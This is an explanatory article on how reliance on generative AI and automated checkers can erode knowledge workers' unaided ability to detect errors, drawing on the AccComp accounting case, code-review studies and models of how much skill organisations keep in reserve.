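# Long-run consequences of knowledge workers losing the ability to work without AI

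## What losing the ability to work without AI means

Knowledge workers produce judgements, documents, designs or software. Many now use generative AI to draft the documents or write the code. Over the years they may lose the skill to do the job and check it by themselves, and newcomers may never acquire it. Researchers who study how people and machines work together have described a version of this problem since the early 1980s, when the machines were plant controllers and autopilots.

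Programming shows how people can lose the ability to work without AI. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, interviewed 53 of its own engineers and researchers, one of whom estimated that 70% or more of the job had become reviewing and revising code. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) imagine a team of such reviewers whose automated analysis tool does most of the detailed checking. The tool works well, reviews go faster, and keeping everyone in practice seems less urgent. Then the tool goes down, or a software change means it can no longer reliably cover part of the work. Company policy is for experienced staff to review the changes themselves, but nobody has established that they still can.

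*Assisted performance* is how well the reviewer and the AI do together, and *unaided performance* is how well the reviewer does when the AI is unavailable. You can infer little about unaided performance from assisted performance. Gan and Gan define an organisation's *verification capacity* as the ability of its people to detect a specified kind of error without the automated checker. The kind of error has to be specified because a team may still spot code that crashes but miss code that leaks passwords.

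### Why the reviewer might fail

If the reviewer tries to work without AI and does badly, there are several possible causes, and fixing one may do nothing about the others.

*Deskilling* is the decline of a person's existing skill through lack of practice. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila studied accountants who had relied on an automated (non-AI) accounting system for more than a decade. When they no longer had the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. People in this position need practice to refresh skills they once had.

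Newcomers may never form a skill if AI does the work they would have learned from. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) calls this "never-skilling". Scientific American also describes a randomised trial at Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the AI group did especially poorly on questions about diagnosing errors. One task and one quiz can't show what happens over a career, but they do show how someone can finish the work without learning what it teaches. Newcomers in this position need to learn the skill for the first time, with the AI held back or set up to teach, rather than take a refresher course.

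*Cognitive offloading* means handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself. It is a habit and need not be a loss. One Anthropic engineer used to learn what a new tool could do by exploring every setting, but now asks the AI and has to ask again whenever a colleague brings the tool up. That matters little for settings, which nobody needs to memorize, but some of the tasks people hand over are the ones that kept them competent. The remedy is to choose which tasks to keep. Some Anthropic engineers already do this by occasionally working through a problem they know Claude could solve.

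*Automation bias* is a separate problem, in which a person accepts a machine's wrong output, or misses what it fails to flag, despite having the skill to notice. Gan and Gan cite a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that experts have the bias too and that training and instructions had not prevented it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that people agree with an AI's decision more often when they see it before forming their own, so asking reviewers for their verdict before showing them the AI's may help more.

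Accepting a wrong answer is not always a bias, though. Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that users should treat an AI's output as one reason to weigh with their own. He rejects the case for deferring completely, which is that adding your own reasons to the verdict of a system that reliably outperforms you risks making you less accurate. The user would still defer by default, except when the question is outside the domain where the system has proved itself, the system shows recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user knows something the system plausibly did not consider. A reviewer who accepts a rare mistake from an excellent tool may therefore have acted reasonably. But a deskilled reviewer is poorly placed to recognise these exceptions.

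Finally, a person may still have the skill but make less effort. Colonoscopists found less without AI once they were used to having it, and the doctors who reported this suggested that clinicians may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible". Mitchell and colleagues describe a related "approval fatigue" in people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own and keep stopping to ask permission. After enough requests, users stop looking closely at what they approve. Rest, rotation or a reason to care might restore performance within a day, whereas lost skill takes longer to rebuild. A low score on an unaided test does not by itself show whether someone has lost the skill or is making less effort.

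### Checking as a skill

People who can no longer write code may also struggle to check it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites work by Simkute and colleagues on how generative AI moves knowledge workers from producing content to evaluating it, a role with its own mental burdens and failures. Checkers need some idea of the right answer before they look at the AI's, and without one they rely on surface signs. Mitchell and colleagues collect examples of users who treat fluent prose or citations as signs of accuracy, and of experienced developers who assume that code is correct because it passed its automated tests.

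A security engineer at Anthropic recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind a very talented junior might suggest. Only someone with experience would have seen the danger. A senior colleague said they know what an answer should look like because they learned software engineering the hard way. Another said that when you fix a difficult bug by hand, you read documentation and code that don't help with the problem but teach you how the whole system works. Claude goes straight to the bug, so you learn less about the system. Anthropic calls the result the "paradox of supervision", because using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that heavy use may erode.

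People learn to check work largely by doing it, but perhaps they could learn in other ways. Gan and Gan allow that simulations, independent diagnosis or designed exercises could replace routine production as the way people learn to check. They note that in medical education, simulation with deliberate practice has taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. Whether exercises can reproduce the range of cases that turn up in ordinary work would have to be established task by task.

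Requiring a human to review AI output does not give the reviewer the skill to do it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites Green's 2022 survey of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people largely cannot perform the required oversight, and that the policies can lend legitimacy to flawed systems.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Most of this literature goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks: watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that automation also takes away the routine work that prepared the operator for both tasks.

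An experienced operator can change the level of a process in a few smooth moves, while an inexperienced one overshoots and the process swings back and forth. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching an automated process may perform like a beginner when taking over. By then something has probably gone wrong and the plant needs unusual actions, so the operator has to be more skilled than average.

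Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall what they use often, and they build working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens. They mostly don't retain classroom teaching without practice. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant, which takes time. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant, which someone who has to take over from a machine at once can't do.

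Monitoring is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore install alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system breaks. Requiring a written log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also compensate for a developing fault and hide it until it is out of control. A harder problem is that the operator must judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable, even though the plant uses the computer because it decides better than the operator. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since a person whose judgement was not good enough to make the decisions has no clear basis for approving them.

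She also thought the automated plants of her day might depend on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. She added that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in human training, because the work itself no longer provides any. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or using simulators, though she admitted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault.

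The paper supports its argument with studies and anecdotes but does not measure how fast operators decline. In an office, the missing half hour matters less, because a lawyer or programmer rarely has to take over within seconds, but the loss of knowledge may matter more. Gan and Gan cite research that found that unused skills decay faster in cognitive tasks, and in tasks that demand accuracy, than in physical ones.

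### Individuals, organisations and professions

Some engineers at Anthropic are not worried about losing their skills. One admitted to atrophying as a software engineer but said the skills could come back if needed. Another said that people who worry about getting rusty are assuming coding will one day return to what it was, and doubted that it would. Programming has become more abstract before. Most engineers no longer understand in depth how a computer manages its memory, yet they still produce working software. Losing some skills in exchange for AI's help may be worthwhile for an individual. But a colleague answered that the skills matter less for working independently than for using AI safely, and losing the ability to use AI safely affects other people too.

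An organisation can survive one person's deskilling if a colleague can still find the error, but it loses the ability to check its work when nobody can. This may happen even if nobody forgets anything, when the people with the skill retire and their successors never learned it. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes the outcome as a firm of sophisticated users of AI output who lack the judgement to see when it is wrong. The gap stays hidden until a truly new problem arrives. The paper adds that a firm which also uses AI to screen its ideas and simulate its customers loses the outside signals that might have warned it. The paper's passage on this outcome is reasoning about what could happen and cites no firm where it has.

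A firm whose staff can no longer work without AI can still hire people who can, as long as the profession has them. If every firm cuts the junior work that trains experts, the whole profession will run short and no single employer can fix the shortage by hiring. Rinta-Kahila expects that coming generations of programmers may not understand the foundations of coding well, and says the same of accounting and law. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), Jacob Sherson of Aarhus University predicts that deskilling and its consequences "will be visible only in hindsight". Society has given up skills before, such as finding one's way without satellite navigation, mostly without regret, but the loss is serious when others depend on someone being able to check the work.

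### When a loss is critical

A loss of skill is *critical* when too few people can detect a serious error in time and others cannot learn to do so before it causes harm. The same loss can therefore be trivial in one office and critical in another. An accountant who has forgotten a routine procedure can look it up, but a team that maintains software a hospital depends on may have only hours to relearn a forgotten skill before an error causes harm.

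The condition depends on an organisation's *reserve*, the unaided skill it holds when its automated checker fails, so a promise to retrain people when the need arises does not meet it. In a hypothetical calculation by Gan and Gan, the required level of skill is 1, 10% of existing skill disappears in each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. The existing skill must then last through three rounds of loss, so the organisation has to start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37. If it starts with exactly 1, it falls below the required level in the second period.

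### How much knowledge work AI already does

The highest figures come from AI companies' reports about themselves. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* (2026) reports that Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 25% in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, with human developers reviewing it. By October, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was calling the 75% figure "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code his engineers touch, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* (2026). At Anthropic, 132 employees who answered a non-anonymous survey in August 2025 estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

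The numbers are lower outside those companies. The software firm Sonar surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The best regular count for the wider economy is the US Census Bureau's fortnightly survey, which is also self-reported. Based on the Census data, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), by the consultancy Kent Applied, reports that 24.6% of all US businesses were using AI in late September and early October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025. The share is much higher among firms with 250 or more employees. An average of 40.7% of them over six surveys had used AI in some business function in the previous two weeks, according to the 22 October release charted in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau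 and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so earlier figures are not comparable.

People can use AI without depending on it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. But the executives averaged only an hour and a half a week with it, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Executives who use AI this little have presumably lost very little of their ability to work without it. The survey does not show how many less senior employees at these firms now spend their days like the engineer at Anthropic.

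## How performance figures can improve while checking gets worse

A firm that wants to know whether its people can still check work without AI will probably start with the figures it already collects. Those figures can all improve even if its reviewers have become much worse at finding errors.

A hypothetical team handles 1,000 items a month. Before AI, the items contain 50 errors, of which reviewers find 45 and 5 reach customers. With AI drafting the work, the items contain 20 errors, but reviewers find 6 and 14 reach customers. The monthly report shows errors found in review falling from 45 to 6, which looks like a large gain in quality, but errors reaching customers have nearly tripled.

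| Hypothetical, per 1,000 items | Before AI | With AI | With AI, if reviewers still caught 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Errors found in review | 45 | 6 | 18 |
| Errors that escape | 5 | 14 | 2 |

The number of errors found is the number made multiplied by the share that reviewers catch, and the firm sees only the number found. In this example, the share caught fell from 90% to 30%. But a firm that found 6 errors could also have reviewers who are as good as ever and an AI that made only 6 or 7 mistakes. To tell the difference, the firm would have to know how many errors there were, for instance by planting some itself.

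Because the AI makes fewer errors, the reviewers could go from catching 90% of errors to catching 75% before customers were any worse off. If the AI consistently made fewer than 5 errors per 1,000 items, customers would be better off even if nobody checked its work. So worse checking does not have to mean worse output, but the firm can't tell from its error count whether checking has already declined too far.

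### What the other figures would show

If reviewers could no longer detect any errors, they would send nothing back, so the volume of finished work would probably rise and turnaround would get shorter.

Reversals may not reveal worse checking, although they look more informative because they happen after the review. A reversal occurs when someone undoes finished work, for example by amending a tax return or removing a software change. More escaped errors should lead to more reversals, but only if someone notices them, and in many offices that would be the same people who missed them in review. If a firm reports reversals as a share of all work, the share can also stay flat while the number of reversals grows with the amount of work.

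Customer satisfaction depends on what customers can see, such as quick replies and clear writing. But people often hire an accountant or lawyer because they can't do the work themselves, so they are badly placed to spot a mistake in it and may not learn of it until years later, from a tax inspector or a court. Until then, faster service could make them more satisfied despite the mistake.

Some firms also track how often staff override the AI's suggestions. That rate would fall towards zero if reviewers stopped noticing errors, but it would also fall if the AI improved. A high rate doesn't show that reviewers are checking well either, because they may be rejecting correct suggestions. Someone would have to judge whether the overrides were right, which takes the same skill the reviewers may have lost.

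### An accounting firm that lost a skill without noticing

Something like this happened at a Finnish firm whose accountants, mentioned earlier, had forgotten routine tasks by the time they lost their automated system. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) returned to it with more interviews. The firm, called AccComp in the papers, has nearly 1,000 employees, and one of its units keeps the books for other companies.

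Part of that work is tracking each client's buildings, machines and cars, and writing down their value over time. This is difficult because a Finnish company may write down an asset by one amount in its accounts and another for tax. Someone has to track the difference, or it builds up over the years and becomes hard to trace. The official rules give little practical guidance, so accountants mostly learn by doing.

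AccComp bought software that did nearly all of this. The accountants typed in what each asset cost and how to depreciate it. The program calculated the depreciation for both purposes, allocated the differences and filled in a form just like the tax office's. It also drafted answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask, and its maker updated it when the law changed. AccComp used the program for over a decade according to the 2018 paper, but for seven years, from 2008 to 2015, according to the 2023 paper.

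Nobody noticed the loss because the outward signs were good. Errors in the tax reports had been frequent but stopped. The tax office had fewer questions, and the auditors did not complain. The accountants were still legally responsible for the reports but submitted them without examining them. One told the researchers that "there was no danger" because the program worked. They rarely opened the feature that explained the program's calculations, and one pasted the program's suggested answers into replies to the tax office. AccComp had put one accountant in charge of keeping the others' knowledge up to date, but another recalled tuning out during the training sessions, and nobody tested what the staff knew.

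In 2015 senior managers replaced the old program with a company-wide accounting system that had no functions for fixed assets. The managers did not realise how much the accountants relied on the old program, and the accountants could not tell them because they themselves did not know everything it did. One accountant recalled talk of leaving out some "luxury feature", which turned out to be the allocation of the depreciation differences. The accountant responsible for the others' knowledge was unhappy with the switch and left soon afterwards.

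Some months later the balance sheets did not match, because nobody had made the allocations. In the 2018 paper the accountants notice this themselves, and by then the allocations had been missing for two years. The 2023 paper adds that the tax office and clients asked about the mismatches, and that one client asked how it could trust AccComp's figures again. AccComp had to call in consultants from the old program's maker to reconstruct the numbers. When the head of the unit asked an accountant where some figures in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the program's report.

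The staff then had to learn the work, some of them for the first time. They read the program's manual and the tax rules, copied its old forms into spreadsheets to work out how it had produced its results, and compared their calculations with old client records. They solved difficult cases together and wrote instructions for the next person. AccComp ran workshops and sent them on Chamber of Commerce courses, which were compulsory this time. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving, and AccComp later tried again to automate some of the repetitive steps. The recovery took about two years even though the old records still existed, the software maker still knew the method and the head of the unit had kept her skills. A firm without these advantages might take longer.

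Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with two self-reinforcing loops. A person who relies on the program pays less attention to the work and loses skill, which makes working by hand harder and relying on the program more attractive. Meanwhile, the firm sees that it is saving time and stops insisting that people keep up their knowledge.

The case is persuasive but small. Only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss themselves, they were recalling events from years before, and nobody had measured their skills before or after. At least one had never done the work by hand before the program arrived, so her problem was never learning the skill, not deskilling. The program also almost never made mistakes, so the trouble began only when managers took it away. Generative AI makes mistakes in everyday use, which gives staff more chances to notice that something is wrong but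 also means errors can get past them while the tool is still running.

### Two studies of AI-assisted programming

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the product. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. AI was responsible for only part of this increase, and the researchers cautiously estimate that it alone multiplied the number by 1.46.

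The usual signs of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that the company merged drifted down from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. A manager looking at these figures would conclude that the company had doubled its output with almost no loss of quality.

The company's review records show 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which human reviewers wrote comments fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half of all pull requests.

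He and colleagues warn that the merge rate is a poor measure of quality once review has become lenient or automated. Reverts and follow-up fixes are better measures, but they miss many defects, and growing volume lowers the share of reverts. The researchers conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests as a whole, but the researchers could not tell whether the fixes were for old defects or new ones that AI had introduced.

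Some of the evidence points the other way. In a comparison of changes by the same developer in the same month, adjusted for size, the AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer between first review and merging. This pattern would be unlikely if reviewers had given up on checking.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured commits, or saved changes to code, by more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive coding agents brought the cumulative rise to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. Releases rose much less. According to MIT Sloan, developers with AI started 50% more projects and published 30% more releases than those without it, but app downloads and user reviews did not rise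 to match.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and zero would mean not at all. People still have to do some work between writing the code and releasing it, and extra AI output cannot easily make up for too little of that work.

Neither study measures unaided skill, because neither tested people without AI. The figures for developers who use AI describe assisted performance. He and colleagues found that human review fell, but this doesn't establish that people had become worse at checking, though losing practice is how that would start. The bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues describe could come from skilled reviewers being careful or from weak ones struggling.

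Other studies of programming measure how much people review code, and their results are mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of pull requests written by AI agents in popular open-source projects. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. But maintainers can read a change without leaving a record. And in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of the five agents studied drew more comments than those by humans.

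*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, found that human comments per thousand lines of code fell for AI-written and other pull requests alike. The paper takes this as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention. That is plausible, but cleaner code would also attract fewer comments. The paper also found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap vanished after weighting by contributor.

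### Capability masking

Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, calls this kind of misreading "capability masking" and describes how it could lead to a lasting loss in five steps:

1. AI produces plausible output that looks like the work of skilled people.
2. Managers conclude that it has replaced their skill.
3. Firms hire less, run with fewer staff and depend more on outside AI suppliers.
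4. Costs build up out of sight, as the remaining staff spend more time checking, undocumented know-how disappears and fewer juniors get trained.
5. Enough firms do this that the wider economy becomes more fragile and power more concentrated.

Masking is the mistake in the second step, and Rohde calls the loss of skill that follows "capability erosion". The distinction is useful because a manager can make the mistake while the staff still have the skill, when it is much easier to correct.

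Rohde describes the paper as a conceptual synthesis and presents no new data. The first step in the argument has the best support, from studies that found AI-generated code still needs human checking. Rohde also cites a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced developers were 19% slower with AI but believed it had made them faster. This shows that people can misjudge how much AI helps them. But the trial used early-2025 tools on large projects the developers knew well, and it did not test whether they were losing skill.

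For the third step, Rohde points to job cuts at Microsoft and to statements about AI and staffing by Amazon and Salesforce, but admits that these do not prove AI replaced the workers one for one. The last two steps are mostly argument. Rohde does not follow any firm from the first step to the last or measure its skills along the way. AccComp offers some support for the idea that good output can hide a loss of skill, but its accountants lost their skills while keeping their jobs, so this can happen without staff cuts.

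The argument also assumes that the AI has not really replaced the skill. Where it has, the managers are right, and a firm may knowingly let the skill lapse because maintaining it costs money. Rohde's warning applies to firms that still need the skill and don't know they are losing it.

### How the loss comes to light

A firm that does not test for the loss may discover it through an outage, a silent failure, a new kind of work, or an error that an outsider finds.

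An outage forces staff to do the work themselves, but a short one may reveal little because people can wait for the tool to come back. AccComp's managers planned a software change that amounted to a permanent outage, yet nobody discovered the missing allocations for months. Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that removing an AI system does not restore the human ability it displaced, but he cites the AccComp case, so his paper is not independent evidence.

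In a silent failure, a checker keeps running but stops catching errors that people rely on it to catch. Imagine that an update left the AI reviewer at He and colleagues' company unable to recognise one kind of security flaw. It would still post reviews on 84% of pull requests, and if the number of errors found fell, managers might take that as good news. People would discover the flaw only if a human reviewer happened to catch it, or after it had done harm. Until then, nobody would have a reason to step in, so a silent failure could last much longer than an outage. AccComp's new accounting system was not a checker, but it caused a similar problem when it left out a step in producing balance sheets and nobody knew the step was missing.

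Unfamiliar work could expose the loss of skill even when the AI is running normally. A new tax law or a new type of fraud may have no close precedent, so staff have to reason from the basics. AccComp's accountants didn't have to do this while they had the program, because its maker updated it for each change in the law. If the maker had made a mistake in an update, the accountants would have had little chance of noticing. Rohde expects firms to discover under this kind of stress that too few people understand their systems, but does not name a firm where this has happened.

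Outsiders can find errors that a firm misses, as the tax office and clients did at AccComp, but only if they check independently. A tax office that used the same software as the accountants might have accepted the same mistakes. Outside checks can also take years. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. As Frimpong recounts, a parliamentary committee reported in 2020 that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The case involved a faulty system, and Frimpong does not claim that lost skill caused it, but it shows how long serious errors can continue before an outside body establishes what happened. AccComp's clients asked questions within months, when the maker of the old program could still repair the figures.

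## Models of a single organisation's choice to maintain skill

AccComp's managers did not know what their accountants had forgotten, but several researchers have built mathematical models of organisations that fully foresee the loss of skill. Even these organisations often let skill decline, because maintaining it costs more than they expect to save. The models show the conditions under which a well-informed organisation would make this choice, but they can't be used to estimate how fast real skills fade, because the researchers chose the numbers for illustration rather than measuring them.

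### How skill and an automated checker combine

Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff look for one kind of error with the help of an automated checker. In each period the organisation decides how much to spend on keeping its staff skilled.

Reviewers can be modelled as giving each item a suspicion score. Faulty items score higher than sound ones on average, but the scores vary, so the two groups overlap. The *sensitivity index*, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. It measures how well reviewers can tell faulty work from sound work, regardless of how readily they flag items.

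Reviewers flag every item that scores above some cutoff. A lower cutoff catches more errors but also raises the *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound items that reviewers wrongly flag. Gan and Gan hold this rate at 5%, because otherwise reviewers could catch every error by flagging everything. A 5% rate puts the cutoff 1.645 standard deviations above the average score for sound items. If d′ is also 1.645, reviewers catch half of the faulty items.

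Reviewers draw on what anyone could notice without special training, on their own trained skill (K) and on the checker. If these sources are independent, their contributions add up once you square d′:

d′² = 0.25 + K + the checker's contribution

The squares of the d′ values add because combining evidence works like averaging measurements. Two independent sources that each give a d′ of 1 on their own give 1.41 together, not 2.

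In the model's main example, 15% of trained skill disappears each period. The organisation can replace it by keeping some routine work for people to do by hand, which sacrifices the speed of automation, or by paying for training, which is cheap in small amounts and gets more expensive as the amount grows. It chooses the mix that minimises the cost of maintaining skill plus the expected harm from missed errors, with later costs counting slightly less.

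The checker is down in 20% of periods over the long run, and its outages tend to be long. A working checker has a 3% chance of being down in the next period, while one that is already down has an 88% chance of staying down.

### Why a better checker leaves less skill behind

In this model, a better checker makes an extra unit of human skill less valuable while the checker works. If the organisation raises its staff's skill from 0.48 to 1.48, the share of errors caught rises from about 53% to 64% with a checker that contributes 2.25 to d′², but only from 99.3% to 99.5% with one that contributes 16. The extra skill costs the same either way, so an organisation with the stronger checker has much less reason to pay for it.

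The extra skill would still raise detection from about 21% to 37% in an outage. But while the checker is working, an outage in the next period is unlikely, and much of the skill the organisation pays for today will have faded before one comes.

Gan and Gan compare three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. In each one, the checker works for a long time before it fails.

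| Checker's contribution to d′² | Share of routine work kept for practice | Trained skill (K) | Errors caught while the checker works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught after ten periods without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 1.00 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 0.31 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

When the strongest checker fails, the staff have only the 0.25 that anyone could contribute and their trained skill of 0.48, so d′² is 0.73 and d′ is 0.854. The average faulty item therefore scores 0.79 standard deviations below the cutoff of 1.645. Assuming a normal distribution, 21.5% of faulty items still score above the cutoff and are caught. While the checker worked, d′² was 16.73 and d′ was 4.09, so 99.3% of errors were caught.

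People with no training in the task would catch 12.6% of errors, so staff who had the strongest checker do little better than novices when it fails. Their organisation foresaw the loss of skill and bears all of the harm from missed errors, so it was not careless. It gave up routine practice completely and kept only a little training, because the first units of training cost less than practice.

The result depends on how human skill and the checker interact. Gan and Gan assume that the staff and the checker supply independent evidence. If both relied on the same faulty reference material, the staff would add less to the checker than the formula implies. If interpreting the checker's output required an expert, a better checker could make skill more valuable.

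In this model, a better checker always lowers the value of extra skill if reviewers may wrongly flag more than about 2.3% of sound work. Under a stricter limit, an item needs a higher score to be flagged, and with a weak checker most faulty items may score well below that cutoff. Further evidence from either the checker or the reviewer's skill then brings more of them close to the cutoff, so a better checker can make skill more valuable. Even then, improving the checker reduces investment in skill if untrained people using it could already catch at least half of the errors.

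### What the better checker is worth

The organisation with the strongest checker is better off on average despite its weak staff. Over a long run of working periods and outages, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. It misses more during outages, 41.3% compared with 23.0%, but its checker works 80% of the time and misses almost no errors when it does. The strong checker also lowers the total cost of maintaining skill and of missed errors.

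The organisation also recovers quickly. It starts rebuilding skill as soon as the checker fails, and the share of errors it catches rises from 21.5% to 36.2% after one period and 62.6% after five. After ten periods, it is about 6 percentage points behind the organisation with the weakest checker. The 21.5% is the worst case, because it follows a long spell in which skill declined. Averaged over all outages in the simulation, the organisation catches 28.2% of errors in the first period.

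This recovery depends on training taking effect one period after it starts. If new reviewers needed several periods to become useful, the staff would stay weak for longer.

The comparison also assumes that errors are no more common during outages, but a faulty software update could both disable the checker and introduce new errors. With the figures above and each organisation's skill unchanged, the two would miss the same number of errors overall if errors were about 2.7 times as common during outages as at other times. An organisation that expected such an increase would keep more skill.

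The length of outages also affects when an organisation invests in skill. Gan and Gan compare two outage patterns for the middle checker, which is down 20% of the time in both. If each period's outage is independent of the last, the first unit of skill is worth 2.46 whether or not the checker is working today. If outages persist, the first unit is worth 4.38 during an outage but only 1.98 while the checker works. An organisation facing long outages therefore has more reason to rebuild skill once an outage has begun and less reason to build it beforehand. A customer cannot tell from a supplier's promise of 80% availability which pattern to expect.

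### How much skill to hold in reserve

The organisation in the model keeps whatever skill is worth its cost. Gan and Gan also ask how much skill the organisation would need to catch a required share of errors throughout an outage.

The skill an organisation needs depends on its target for catching errors. Catching 50% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate requires a d′ of 1.645, which makes d′² 2.71. Anyone can contribute 0.25 of that 2.71, so trained skill has to supply the other 2.46, which is the amount held by the organisation with the middle checker. Catching 90% at the same false-alarm rate requires 8.31 from trained skill, about 3.4 times as much. An organisation can estimate these quantities by testing its own reviewers, as a later section explains.

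Meeting the target on the first day is not enough if the outage lasts, because skill keeps fading until new training takes effect. Suppose a share q of skill survives from each period to the next, and training that starts when the checker fails first helps L periods later. The existing staff must cover the period in which the outage begins and the L − 1 periods after it. In the last of these, only q^(L−1) of their original skill remains. This remainder must be at least the required skill, so:

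starting skill ≥ required skill ÷ q^(L−1)

The earlier example used this rule with 90% survival and a four-period lag, which gave a reserve of about 1.37 for a requirement of 1. The reserve grows quickly as training takes longer, to 2.09 with a lag of eight periods and 3.19 with a lag of twelve.

Training already under way reduces the reserve an organisation needs. If a group of trainees will add 0.2 in the period after the outage begins, the organisation in the four-period example needs to start with only 1.15. The reserve can also be smaller if the outage ends sooner, outside experts can arrive in time, or checking by hand during the outage keeps people in practice.

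This rule depends only on the target, the rate of loss and the time before help arrives. Unlike the results about better checkers, it does not depend on how an organisation weighs costs or on whether AI caused its skills to decline. The rate of loss may be hard to predict, though, and the rule applies only after someone has noticed that the checker has failed. If the failure goes unnoticed, the organisation could use up its reserve before anyone starts training.

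### A minimum standard or the lowest expected cost

An organisation that minimises expected cost gives little weight to unlikely events. But a minimum standard, such as catching at least half of the errors whenever the checker fails, applies no matter how unlikely the failure is. The organisation with the strongest checker falls far short of this standard even though it minimises its expected cost.

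Gan and Gan calculate how much the standard would add to each organisation's cost per period, in the model's units. All three organisations start with a trained skill of 2.5, so these costs do not correspond to the rows of the earlier table.

| Checker's contribution to d′² | Lowest expected cost | Extra cost of catching at least 50% | Extra cost if the organisation bears 30% of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
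| 2.25 | 1.835 | 0 | 0.030 |
| 6.25 | 1.203 | 0 | 0.117 |
| 16 | 0.701 | 0.106 | 0.190 |

The standard adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because those organisations would keep enough skill anyway. With the strongest checker, it raises the total cost by about 15%, to 0.807. This is still a third less than with the middle checker, so in this example an organisation can buy the best checker and keep its people in practice at a lower total cost.

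Whether the extra 15% is worth paying depends on how bad it would be to miss errors during an outage. One argument for a standard is that, unlike the lowest-cost calculation, it does not require an estimate of how often the checker will fail and for how long. Serious failures are rare, so an organisation may learn little about either from its own records.

Organisations often bear only part of the harm their mistakes cause, and they keep less skill as a result. If the organisation with the middle checker bears 30% of the harm, its trained skill falls from 2.46 to 0.57, and the share of errors it catches when the checker fails falls from 50% to 23%. At that 30% share, the standard leaves the organisation worse off with any of the three checkers, as the last column shows. With the middle checker, an organisation that bore less than about 3.4% of the harm would never invest in skill.

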